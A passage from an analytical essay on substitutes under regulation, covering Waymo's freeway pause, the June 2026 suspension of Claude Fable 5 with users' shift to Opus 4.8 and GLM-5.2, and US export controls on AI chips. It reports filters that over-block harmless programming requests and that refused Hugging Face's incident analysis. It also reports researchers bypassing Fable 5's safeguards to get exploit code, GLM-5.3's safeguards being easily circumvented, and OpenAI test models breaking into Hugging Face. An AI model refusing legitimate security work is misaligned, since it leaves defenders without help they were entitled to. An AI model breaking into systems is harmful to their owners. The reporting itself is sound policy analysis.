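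Passengers who would have taken a driverless car on the freeway now have three main options: take a human-driven car, accept a slower driverless trip on city streets, or stay at home. During the pause in May, Hawkins, a reporter for The Verge, wrote that Waymo's app replaced freeway trips of a few minutes with much longer ones on local roads. Nobody has published figures on how many passengers took the longer trips and how many found a human driver.

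Researchers with access to trip records could find out whether riders switched to human-driven cars by comparing the five areas that lost freeway rides with the eight that never had them, before and after each pause. The return of freeway rides in the summer provides a further check, because any switch should then have partly reversed.

### Why the record on streets can't settle the freeway question

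Human drivers crash less often on freeways, which have no intersections and few pedestrians. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, 2025), a study by Waymo researchers, found that human drivers' injury-crash rate was 1.7 to 2.8 times as high on streets as on freeways, depending on the city. In Phoenix, the freeway rate was 0.7 per million miles.

A driverless car with a rate of 0.7 on Phoenix's freeways would therefore be no safer than a human driver, but it would look much safer compared with the human average for all roads. Waymo puts the human rate on the Phoenix streets it uses at 1.95. If half of all driving were on freeways, the human average for both kinds of road would be about 1.3, and the car would seem to be in about half as many crashes as a human driver.

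Waymo's figure for city streets has a different problem, which is that freeways typically have other kinds of crashes. Nearly half of the 841 crashes Waymo says it avoided were collisions at intersections, where it had 96 percent fewer than human drivers. About half of police-reported freeway crashes are rear-end collisions, and Waymo reduced injuries from those by only 48 percent on city streets.

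The effect of the pause depends on a crash rate that nobody has published. Suppose that Waymo's cars would have driven 10 million freeway miles in Phoenix, and that the pause affects those miles as follows:

- Half move to human drivers on the same freeways, at 0.7 injury crashes per million miles. That makes 3.5 crashes.
- Three million miles move to driverless trips on city streets by routes that are 20 percent longer. Waymo's rate on Phoenix streets is 0.56 per million miles, so these trips add 2.0 crashes.
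- The remaining two million miles are trips that people no longer take.

With the pause, the total is 5.5 injury crashes. If Waymo's cars are no safer than human drivers on freeways, they would have been in 7, so the pause prevents 1.5. If they are 82 percent safer there, as on city streets, they would have been in only 1.3, so the pause adds about 4.2. Under these assumptions, the pause increases injury crashes only if Waymo's cars are more than about 21 percent safer than human drivers on freeways. They may well be, but their record on city streets can't establish that.

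The shares and the extra distance are invented, and a different mix would move the break-even point. If everybody switched to human drivers, the pause would backfire if Waymo's cars were even slightly safer. In this example, a driverless trip on city streets has a slightly lower injury rate than a human-driven trip on the freeway, even after allowing for the longer route, so the slower driverless trip may be a fairly safe substitute.

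Scanlon and colleagues calculated how many freeway miles it would take to show that driverless cars crash less often than human drivers. If driverless cars had 75 percent fewer crashes, it would take between 1.8 million and 6.5 million miles to show this for police-reported crashes, and 0.7 billion to 1.9 billion miles for fatal ones. Waymo says it has driven too few freeway miles so far to make a comparison. A result for minor crashes could come fairly soon after freeway rides resume, but it may not apply to deaths, because pedestrians are involved in 1 percent or less of police-reported freeway crashes and 9 to 21 percent of fatal ones.

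### The case for the regulators

Construction workers are among the few people who regularly stand on a freeway. A vehicle travelling at more than 60 miles an hour has over a 75 percent chance of seriously injuring a pedestrian it hits, according to research that Scanlon and colleagues cite. Injury statistics don't include a car that drives through a closed lane without hitting anyone. Waymo could therefore have an excellent average record while still putting road crews, who don't benefit from the rides, in unusual danger.

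Human drivers also enter closed lanes, but one driver's mistake doesn't make the next driver more likely to repeat it. Waymo's cars share software, so a fault in one may affect thousands. Three cars entering the same closure suggests a common fault rather than three unrelated mistakes. Shared software also makes a repair more valuable, because a single update can correct every car. Human drivers are clearly a worse substitute in this respect, because no regulator could correct a bad habit in all of them at once or take them all off freeways within days, as Waymo did with its cars.

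California regulators told KQED that the November incidents followed restrictions and corrective measures from May, so the milder approach evidently had not solved the problem. A ban gives Waymo a stronger reason to find a lasting fix, since it can't sell freeway rides in the state until it has one. Its engineers can still learn from freeway driving in the meantime, because Waymo is continuing tests with trained specialists on board, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026).

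Whether a pause for repairs prevents more harm than it causes depends mainly on how long it lasts. In the less favourable version of the Phoenix example, a pause that displaced 10 million miles would add about four injury crashes. The repair would outweigh that if it later prevented more than four crashes of similar severity across the cities where Waymo uses freeways. If the pause lasted for years and displaced hundreds of millions of miles, repairing one fault would be much less likely to prevent as many crashes as the pause added.

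RAND's researchers also saw reason for some caution. Kalra warned that public anger over one crash could "grind the industry to a halt" and so cause the greatest loss of life. She thought the best policy probably lay between allowing cars that are barely better than the average human driver and waiting for nearly perfect ones. If a driverless car killed a road worker after the same fault had recurred for months, regulators might come under pressure to ban the cars from city streets as well, where the evidence that they prevent injuries is strongest.

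A narrower restriction might protect road crews and displace fewer trips. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes rules that require driverless cars to leave an area, and stay out of it, during a public safety emergency. Officials could apply a similar rule to freeway construction sites and leave the rest of the freeway open. But that would work only if road crews reported every closure promptly and the cars reliably obeyed. The cars' failure to stay out of closed lanes led to the ban in the first place.

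## What users did when Claude Fable 5 was withdrawn for 19 days

People who lost the AI model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 had a close substitute in Claude Opus 4.8, which the same company had released 12 days before Fable 5. Programmers went back to Opus 4.8 for most of the work that researchers can trace, and they finished about as much of it as before.

Many news reports instead described users switching to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Its use grew quickly during the suspension, but the growth began when Z.ai published the model, not when Fable 5 was withdrawn. The available figures don't show how much the suspension added.

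### From launch to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. They are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong protections against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 has fewer protections, and only a small group of trusted organisations could use it, to defend software against attack.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an order to keep both models from all foreign nationals, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in, so it switched the models off for everyone. This also cut off millions of Americans whom the order did not cover. Anthropic's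 other models stayed available.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software weaknesses and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same weaknesses, and that every model Anthropic tested could write the same code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but if its findings were right, the government's order took away very little that an attacker couldn't get elsewhere.

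The government lifted the order on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on rules for future models and report malicious activity. The Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the restrictions.

Fable 5 was less convenient to use after its return. A new filter blocked more than 99 percent of attempts to use the technique Amazon had reported, but it also blocked harmless requests in everyday programming more often. Subscribers could spend only half their weekly allowance on Fable 5 until July 7, and after that they had to pay for it separately.

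### How losing Fable 5 affected programmers

Hua used the suspension to test whether a model with higher scores helps programmers get more done. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of programming problems, Fable 5 had solved 80.0 percent and Opus 4.8 69.2 percent. The study used records from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Programmers propose changes to a project there by opening pull requests, and somebody merges each one if it is good enough. Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, can add a line that names the model, so Hua could tell which model had helped with some of the pull requests.

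The 297 programmers in the affected group had each opened at least one pull request naming Fable 5 during the three days before the suspension. The 8,908 in the comparison group had named Opus 4.8 at some point between May 26 and July 15 but never Fable 5. Hua looked at whether each pull request was part of the project within seven days. In outline, the model is

merged within 7 days = programmer effect + day effect + b0 × before launch + b1 × available + b3 × restored + error

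This is difference-in-differences, with programmer and day effects in place of the state and year effects in the OxyContin study. The three terms with a b apply only to the Fable 5 users, and each b measures how far their merge rate in that period differed from their rate during the suspension. The estimated effect of having Fable 5 is the average of b1 and b3. Averaging them helps because, if the group's merge rate was steadily rising for some other reason, b1 would be too low and b3 too high, and the errors would partly cancel.

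During the first three days, 82.3 percent of the group's Claude-labeled pull requests listed Fable 5. During the suspension, 0.9 percent listed Fable 5 and 74.6 percent listed Opus 4.8.

The merge rate hardly changed. It was 1.4 percentage points higher when the group had access to Fable 5, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −1.4 to +4.3, so access may have lowered the rate slightly, had no effect or raised it modestly. The estimate b0 compares two periods in which nobody had Fable 5, so it should be close to zero, but it was −2.6. The merge rate can therefore differ by more than the main estimate without any change in access.

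Programmers didn't use Fable 5 for everything even when it was available. Hua estimates a gain of 2.7 points for a pull request that used it, with an interval from −2.6 to +8.0. The group didn't slow down during the suspension. Its members opened an average of 4.8 pull requests a day before the launch, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 afterwards, though Hua had no reliable comparison group for these counts.

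Because nineteen days is a short period, Hua also studied five occasions in 2026 when programmers chose to move to a newer Claude model. Among the 1,208 programmers who switched, the merge rate changed by −0.9 points, with an interval from −1.9 to +0.2. Hua suspects that programmers mostly give AI tools tasks the older model could already handle, so a better model makes little difference.

### What the pull requests leave out

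The merge rate is a limited measure of code quality. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, the programmer who opened the request also merged it 95 percent of the time, and 90 percent of the requests had no approval from any other account. The study therefore mostly measures whether programmers were satisfied with their own work. The merge rate would not show whether Fable 5 wrote code with fewer hidden faults or saved its users an hour on each task.

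The merge rate also had little room to rise. During the suspension the group merged 91.8 percent of its pull requests within a week, so even a perfect model could have added only 8.2 points. Hua therefore checked the share merged within an hour, which was much lower, and again found no difference, though the interval was wide, from −5.8 to +5.8 points.

The 74.6 percent figure is weaker evidence of where people went than it first appears, because it covers only pull requests with a Claude label and leaves out anyone who moved to GLM-5.2 or GPT-5.5. During the suspension, only 6.7 percent of the group's pull requests had that label, so the records link about 5 percent of the group's pull requests to Opus 4.8. Nobody knows which tools, if any, the programmers used for most of the rest.

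However, the share with a Claude label was also 6.7 percent before Fable 5 came out. If much of the group had left Claude during the suspension, the share should have dropped below that level. A mass departure therefore seems unlikely, unless the people who stayed began to label their work more often.

After Fable 5 returned, only 26.9 percent of the labelled pull requests named it. People may have got used to Opus 4.8, but the usage cap, the extra charge and the stricter filter also discouraged them from going back, and Anthropic had released another model, Sonnet 5, on June 30. One programmer's custom label also lowered the figure, because it mentioned Claude without naming a model and appeared on about 28 percent of the group's labelled pull requests in that period. Without those pull requests, Fable 5's share rises to about 37 percent, which is still less than half its share in the first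 three days, when many people were trying out a new product.

Nobody could have come to rely on Fable 5 in those three days, whereas many people who misused OxyContin had depended on it for years. Withdrawing a model that companies had built into their products over a year would probably cause more disruption, even if the older model was nearly as good.

### Did users move to GLM-5.2?

Some experts expected the order to help Anthropic's competitors. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, a research centre in Washington, said in Axios's *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* that export controls always encourage "the development of alternative suppliers". He added that customers who fear losing access to future American models have a good reason to choose open ones.

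Z.ai first released GLM-5.2 one day after the order, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, and published the weights on June 16. The best public record of what happened next is from OpenRouter, which routes requests to many companies' models. *Quantitative Analysis*, a blog post about the suspension, collected OpenRouter's traffic data for June. The table shows each company's share of the tokens that users sent.

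| Share of OpenRouter traffic (percent) | June 2–8 | June 9–15 | June 16–22 | June 23–29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1 | 20.7 | 17.7 | 17.6 |
| Z.ai (GLM models) | 0 | 0 | 4.7 | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek, Xiaomi, MiniMax and Tencent | 66.8 | 67.6 | 62.5 | 59.1 |
| Google and OpenAI | 13.9 | 11.6 | 12.0 | 11.8 |

The zeros for Z.ai can't be right, because daily figures in the same post show its older model, GLM-5.1, handling about 63 billion tokens a day in early June, or nearly 2 percent of the total. Z.ai's real gain was therefore closer to 5 percentage points than to 6.7.

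*Quantitative Analysis* concludes that GLM took most of the 3.1 points of share that Anthropic lost after the second week. But Fable 5 launched that week, and curiosity had pushed Anthropic's share up. Compared with the week before the launch, Anthropic lost only 1.5 points. Total traffic also grew from about 24 trillion to 32 trillion tokens a week, so Anthropic's models handled roughly a fifth more tokens at the end of June than before the launch.

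The other four Chinese companies lost the most, with their combined share falling by 8.5 points after the second week. All five Chinese companies together had 67.6 percent of the traffic in that week and 65.8 percent at the end of the month. These are net figures, so they can't show which users moved where, but the simplest explanation is that GLM-5.2 mostly replaced other Chinese models and that the suspension did not increase the use of Chinese models as a whole.

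The timing also suggests that the release of GLM-5.2 mattered more than the order. On Monday, June 15, the first working day without Fable 5, GLM traffic was 50 billion tokens, below its usual level. It jumped to 262 billion on Tuesday, when GLM-5.2 appeared on OpenRouter, reached 600 billion on Wednesday and later settled at around 330 billion. But a single working day is weak evidence, because some people who had lost Fable 5 may have used Opus 4.8 on Monday and tried GLM-5.2 as soon as they could.

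If people used GLM-5.2 only because they couldn't get Fable 5, GLM-5.2's traffic should have dropped in July. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, which covers the period to August, puts GLM-5.2 at about 570 billion tokens a day. That would be around 7 percent of OpenRouter's traffic, about the same as at the end of June, although the two sources may count tokens differently. The order may have made little difference, or it may have made customers afraid of the next shutdown, as Chorzempa described, and that fear would have continued after July 1.

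GLM-5.2 also had advantages unrelated to the order. *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (Axios, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 cost roughly half as much to run as leading American models. Its price per token makes it look cheaper than it is, because it used about 42,000 tokens for a typical task, compared with 16,000 for GPT-5.5. People were also moving to Chinese models long before June. *Chinese AI models hit 61% market share on OpenRouter* (Gülen, 2026) reports that these models already accounted for 61 percent of OpenRouter's traffic in February.

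OpenRouter's customers can switch models more easily than most users, because they reach many companies' models through one service and only have to change a setting. The figures leave out people who use Claude through Anthropic's own apps. If even OpenRouter's customers mostly stayed with Anthropic, other Claude users probably did too.

An analyst could use OpenRouter's records to test whether the order caused the switch to GLM-5.2. The test would compare accounts that used Fable 5 between June 9 and June 12 with accounts that used only Opus 4.8 on those days. If the order caused the switch, use of GLM-5.2 should have grown more among the Fable 5 accounts. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

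### Were the substitutes worse?

Opus 4.8 is an older substitute, though by only 12 days, and it is somewhat less capable than Fable 5. Its safeguards are also weaker. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that tests found Fable 5's safeguards substantially more effective than those of any model already in use. Anthropic had also begun keeping Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so it could investigate attempts at misuse.

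Opus 4.8 has weaker safeguards than Fable 5, but it isn't more dangerous overall because it is also less useful to an attacker. Anthropic believed Fable 5's extra safeguards reduced its risk to about the level of existing models. If so, the move to Opus 4.8 made little difference to safety. If the government was right that Fable 5 was too risky, users moved to a safer model. Either way, Anthropic had as much control as before, because Opus 4.8 runs on servers where Anthropic can monitor it, correct it or switch it off.

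GLM-5.2 was a bigger step down in ability. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, found that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. But it performed about as well overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months older. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 percent on rewriting programs in another programming language, compared with 60.7 percent for Opus 4.8. On turning known software flaws into working attacks, it scored 21.4 percent and Opus 4.8 scored 38.1 percent. The assessment did not include Fable 5, but an earlier Anthropic model, Mythos Preview, scored 57.2 percent on the attack test.

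*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reached a similar result. GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier on short hacking tasks. On a simulated 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model almost seven months older. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* also found that GLM-5.2 often completed the first stages of a long attack but then failed to finish.

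GLM-5.2's safeguards are clearly weaker. It refused most of CAISI's requests that stated a malicious purpose, but it never refused during ten longer tasks that involved developing an attack. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the campaign group SaferAI found GLM-5.2 refused none of its hacking and biology tasks. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't complete the hacking test on it. The CAISI and SaferAI results for GLM-5.2 are compatible if the model mainly refuses when users openly state bad intentions.

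These refusals matter less than they would for a closed model, because anyone who runs GLM-5.2 on their own computers can remove them. No one can take the model back, either. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, found nine companies offering it through OpenRouter alone. If Z.ai withdrew GLM-5.2, the other companies could keep selling it.

GLM-5.2 is much harder to control than Fable 5, but the suspension didn't necessarily do much harm by encouraging people to use it. A programmer who repairs an online shop with GLM-5.2 poses no new danger just because nobody can recall the model. The loss of control matters when the user is an attacker, and attackers already had a reason to prefer GLM-5.2 because it refuses less. Z.ai would presumably have published the weights even if Fable 5 had stayed available.

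The suspension would have backfired if it had caused more attacks than it prevented, but there is no evidence that it caused or prevented any. The clearest harms were that it disrupted customers' work and damaged their trust in American suppliers. That lost trust could do more harm over time if it brings Z.ai more revenue to spend on stronger open-weight models.

### Restricting some requests

A supplier can also block particular requests and keep the model available for others. When Fable 5's filters stop a request, Anthropic tells the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8. The supplier therefore chooses the substitute and still controls it.

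This matters because Anthropic deliberately set the filters to stop many requests that are probably harmless. Suppose that 10 out of 10,000 programming requests are harmful, and that a filter catches all 10 but also stops 5 percent of the others. It would then stop about 500 harmless requests. If the model simply refused them, 500 users would have a reason to try another company. If Opus 4.8 answers instead, most of them get what they need, and Hua's results suggest that many would hardly notice the difference. (The numbers are invented, but fallbacks can be common on difficult work. In one programming test, Hua notes, Fable 5 handed over to Opus 4.8 in one of every five runs.)

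Falling back to another model fails when that model refuses too. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, Hugging Face's security team first tried to analyse the attack with Claude Opus and Fable, but filters blocked the requests because the records contained real attack commands. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the team then used GLM-5.2 and finished in hours what would normally take days.

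This is better evidence of a switch to GLM-5.2 than anything in the traffic data, because the people who switched explained why. The less controllable model was also the better tool here, because Hugging Face could run it on its own machines and it did the job that the safer models refused. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks people overstate such benefits, since criminals can change their methods in a week and a hospital can't change its defences that fast. A filter that recognised verified security teams would have removed the reason to switch in this case without helping attackers.

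### Restricting who gets a new model

Another option is to limit a model's first release. In June 2026 the US government asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners at first, and OpenAI agreed. Nobody lost a tool they had been using, but everyone outside the partner group kept an older model for longer, much as power companies kept their old boilers. This kind of substitution is hard to measure because there is no moment when people switch.

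Anthropic had also restricted Mythos Preview in April, giving it only to organisations that defend important software. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these partners found more than 10,000 weaknesses before attackers had a comparable model. About five months after the announcement, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had similar hacking capabilities, and simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time in simulated tests. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but the delay they describe fits AISI's estimate that open-weight models are four to seven months behind.

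The limited release therefore gave defenders a head start of some months, and its value depends on how many of those weaknesses they repaired in that time. Axios reported in August 2026 that Z.ai planned a similar step on a smaller scale, holding back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. That is enough time to fix some faults, but users can remove the safeguards once they have the weights.

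A limited release may also slow the development of substitutes. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suspect that Z.ai trained GLM-5.2 partly on answers from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, a practice called distillation. Nobody has confirmed this. If competitors do copy models this way, a model that only vetted partners can use is harder to copy. Withdrawing a model after its launch offers less protection, since competitors may already have collected the answers they want.

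Anthropic has since gone further and paused the general release of new frontier models, those among the most capable in existence, until its filters against misuse improve. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pause on November 30, 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Customers keep the models they already have, so they have little reason to leave unless competitors release something much better during the pause. If customers did leave, OpenRouter's weekly figures would probably show it first, because its customers can switch easily.

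## Export controls on AI chips and limits on computing power

Anyone can copy an open-weight model such as GLM-5.2 for almost nothing, but only a few companies can make the chips that train and run such models. The United States has restricted sales of these chips to China since 2022. Chinese companies have turned to weaker chips, smuggled chips, chips rented abroad and methods that need less computing power.

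These substitutes have probably replaced much, but not all, of what China lost. Many are slower or more expensive, which is what the controls' supporters wanted. But the switch to substitutes has left the US government knowing less about how much computing power Chinese companies have and where it is.

### Why governments try to control chips

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) quotes earlier researchers who called computing power "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips, which fill a large building and use a lot of electricity. A seller can refuse to supply them, and an inspector can count them. None of this is true of a model's weights, which fit on a few hard drives.

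The supply chain also depends on very few companies. Nvidia designs most of the leading chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. US rules cover chips made abroad with American technology, so the US government can affect sales almost anywhere by regulating those few companies.

### US controls since 2022

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department barred sales to China of chips that exceeded limits on both calculating speed and the speed of their links to other chips. Nvidia then designed the A800 and H800 for China, which calculated about as fast as the banned versions but had slower links. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese customers bought about 238,000 of them before the department extended the ban to them in October 2023. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, calculated only about 15 percent as fast as the company's best chip at the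 time.

The department began requiring a licence for the H20 in April 2025 and relaxed the requirement in July, after which the Chinese government restricted imports of the chip. In January 2026 the United States also agreed to consider sales of the much faster H200. It approved ten Chinese buyers, but a US official told Congress in July 2026 that exports had been minimal, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

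Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of these chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the company then stopped shipping them without saying why. About 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. China's own government has therefore caused part of the shortage since 2025, so US controls don't explain everything that Chinese companies have done since then.

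The newest US rule took effect on November 19, 2026. It restricts chip sales to data centres anywhere in the world that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk that someone will divert them.

### Where China's computing power comes from

ChinaTalk added up every source it could find and estimated a total equivalent to 2.8 million Nvidia H100s, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. The H100 is a leading chip from 2022, and the comparison is based on how much calculating a chip can do at top speed. The total is about a seventh of the computing power of all leading AI chips sold worldwide.

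| Source | H100-equivalents | For the user | For the US government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | Mostly weaker | Easy to count |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | Weaker and less efficient | Possible to estimate, impossible to withhold |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | As capable, but expensive and without support | Very hard to count |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | As capable | Hard to see, but possible to cut off |

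A substitute that is worse for the user can be better for the government that imposed the control. A Chinese engineer would rather have a smuggled chip than a slow one that Nvidia sold legally, while a US official would rather the engineer had the slow one.

### Larger numbers of weaker chips

A company that can't buy the best chip can often buy several weaker ones. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese customers bought nearly 1.5 million H20s, with the combined computing power of 224,000 H100s, or about 6.7 H20s per H100. Unlike the H20, the A100, which could legally be sold to China until October 2022, is an older chip than the H100. It takes about 3.2 A100s to match one H100. An A100 is rated at 400 watts and an H100 at 700, so the A100s use about 1.8 times as much electricity for the same work.

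The real penalty is larger for training, because the chips have to exchange results constantly, and using more chips means more communication. But a count in H100-equivalents understates how useful the H20 is for running trained models. The speed at which a model answers users depends heavily on how fast the chip can read its memory, and Nvidia gave the H20 very fast memory. According to ChinaTalk, it is arguably better than an H100 for this work. The 2023 controls therefore made it harder to train new models but did much less to stop companies from running the ones they had.

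These sales are also the part of the total that ChinaTalk is most confident about, because Nvidia and AMD are public companies that report their revenue.

### Chinese-made chips

Huawei is China's largest maker of AI chips. Its main chip for 2026, the Ascend 950, is about half as fast as Nvidia's H100 and a seventh as fast as the B300, according to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026). Somala and Bye expect Huawei to make 1.5 million chips this year and Nvidia about 6 million. At those speeds and volumes, Huawei would produce roughly a twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia.

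Huawei partly makes up for this by connecting more chips. It plans systems of 8,192 chips, while Nvidia's fastest links connect 72. But data moves more slowly between distant chips in a system that large, so users don't get the full benefit. Software is another problem. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will keep training on Western chips when they can get them.

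Even so, Chinese chips are replacing Nvidia's in China. They had more than half of the Chinese market by July 2026, though Nvidia still dominated the training of leading models, according to *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026). Some companies now say they train large models on domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by the delivery company Meituan that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips.

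Huawei could fall further behind Nvidia even as its share of the Chinese market grows. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei's output could drop from just under 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 to around 1 percent by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. One reason is that the United States also restricts sales of the machines that print the densest chips, so it has limited the substitute as well as the original product. Regulators tried to do the same when they banned whole classes of fentanyl-like drugs.

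Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* finds that Chinese chip production sped up as export controls tightened, though it calls this a correlation. The controls very likely helped Huawei grow, since they removed its strongest competitor from much of its home market. But China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022, the United States had already placed Huawei under separate restrictions in 2019, and China has since turned away Nvidia chips that the United States was willing to sell. Demand for AI chips was also growing quickly everywhere.

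Chinese-made chips may be the hardest of these substitutes for the US government to control. It can trace a smuggled chip back to a distributor or require Nvidia to change the next design, but it has no such influence over a chip that Huawei designs and a Chinese factory makes.

### Smuggling

Gomes describes a smuggling network that US prosecutors broke up by December 2025. It had moved at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025, using false shipping papers to hide their destination. In the largest known case, prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips through a company that sent many of them on to China.

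Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Several other cases imply a price of about $25,000 a chip. At that price, the $160 million network accounts for roughly 6,400 chips, or 1 percent of the estimated total.

Epoch AI made this estimate in two ways. First, it added up the chips in known cases, reduced the figure for allegations that might be false, and scaled it up on the assumption that investigators and reporters find about a quarter of all smuggling. That gave 530,000. Second, it multiplied the number of black-market sellers in China by the amount each one sells, which gave 700,000. The similar results are mildly reassuring, but the one-quarter share is mostly a guess. If investigators and reporters had found 80 percent of all smuggling, the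 first figure would be much lower.

According to Epoch AI, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling could explain the difference, but customs figures often disagree for more ordinary reasons.

Smuggled chips are no less capable than legal ones. The black market's most popular product in 2025 was the B200, which is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100. Buyers pay perhaps 1.5 to 2 times the normal price and can't ask Nvidia for repairs. C4ADS (2026), a research group that studies illicit trade, found that universities and research institutes were probably acquiring restricted chips directly.

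The three months when H20 sales needed a licence provide a rough test of whether stricter controls increase smuggling. Before then, China imported about 45,000 to 50,000 H100-equivalents of H20s every three months. The Financial Times reported that between April and July 2025 smugglers brought in over $1 billion worth of chips, which Epoch AI converts to about 44,000 H100-equivalents. On these figures alone, smuggling appears to have replaced nearly all of the lost sales.

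However, much of that smuggling would probably have happened anyway. Epoch AI's estimate for the whole of 2025 averages 120,000 H100-equivalents a quarter, far more than the newspaper found during the ban. A better test would compare black-market prices before, during and after those three months. If buyers who lost the H20 turned to smugglers, prices should have jumped in April and dropped in July.

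### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't legally buy an Nvidia chip could usually rent one in another country. It sent its data and programs over the internet to a data centre in, say, Malaysia, and the chips there did the work. Megaspeed, a company based in Singapore, spent billions of dollars on Nvidia chips for data centres in Southeast Asia and sold the use of them to Chinese technology companies, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. (US officials also suspect that some of Megaspeed's chips ended up in China. It had imported at least 136,000, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at its sites.)

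Rented cloud chips are the largest source in ChinaTalk's estimate and also the least certain, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million H100-equivalents. American cloud companies would not tell ChinaTalk how much of their capacity serves Chinese customers, and no law required them to tell the government. ChinaTalk thinks that long distances make rented chips unsuitable for large training runs. That seems doubtful, because during training the chips mostly exchange data with each other inside the data centre, and little of it has to travel to or from China.

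Renting chips was hard for the US government to see but still easier to control than smuggling. The owner of a data centre knows who pays for it and can end the service at any time, but once a chip is inside China, nobody outside the country can cut off access to it.

BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that administers export controls, says the new rule aims to stop companies from using remote access to get around existing limits. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a seller needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly 760 H100s. Data centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days to get a licence, or the United States may refuse them chips in future.

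If the rule works, Chinese companies will have to replace up to a third of their computing power. Some may rent from many small providers that each stay below the limit. Others will probably buy smuggled or Huawei chips, over which the US government has less control than over rented ones. The rule could therefore reduce China's total computing power while making the rest harder to monitor. It has been in force for less than three weeks, so nobody has measured either effect.

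### Did the controls make Chinese AI more efficient?

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones on many tests and was far cheaper to use. Many commentators concluded that the chip controls had backfired by forcing Chinese engineers to find better methods.

DeepSeek adapted to the chips it had. It built R1 on an earlier model, V3, which it trained on 2,048 H800s. Nvidia had designed these chips, with slowed links between chips, to satisfy the first US export rule. V3 has many specialised parts called experts, spread across many machines, and uses only about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each piece of text. Sending data between machines was slow, so DeepSeek limited each piece to experts on at most four machines. It also wrote software that kept the chips calculating while they waited for data, and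 it did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which take less memory.

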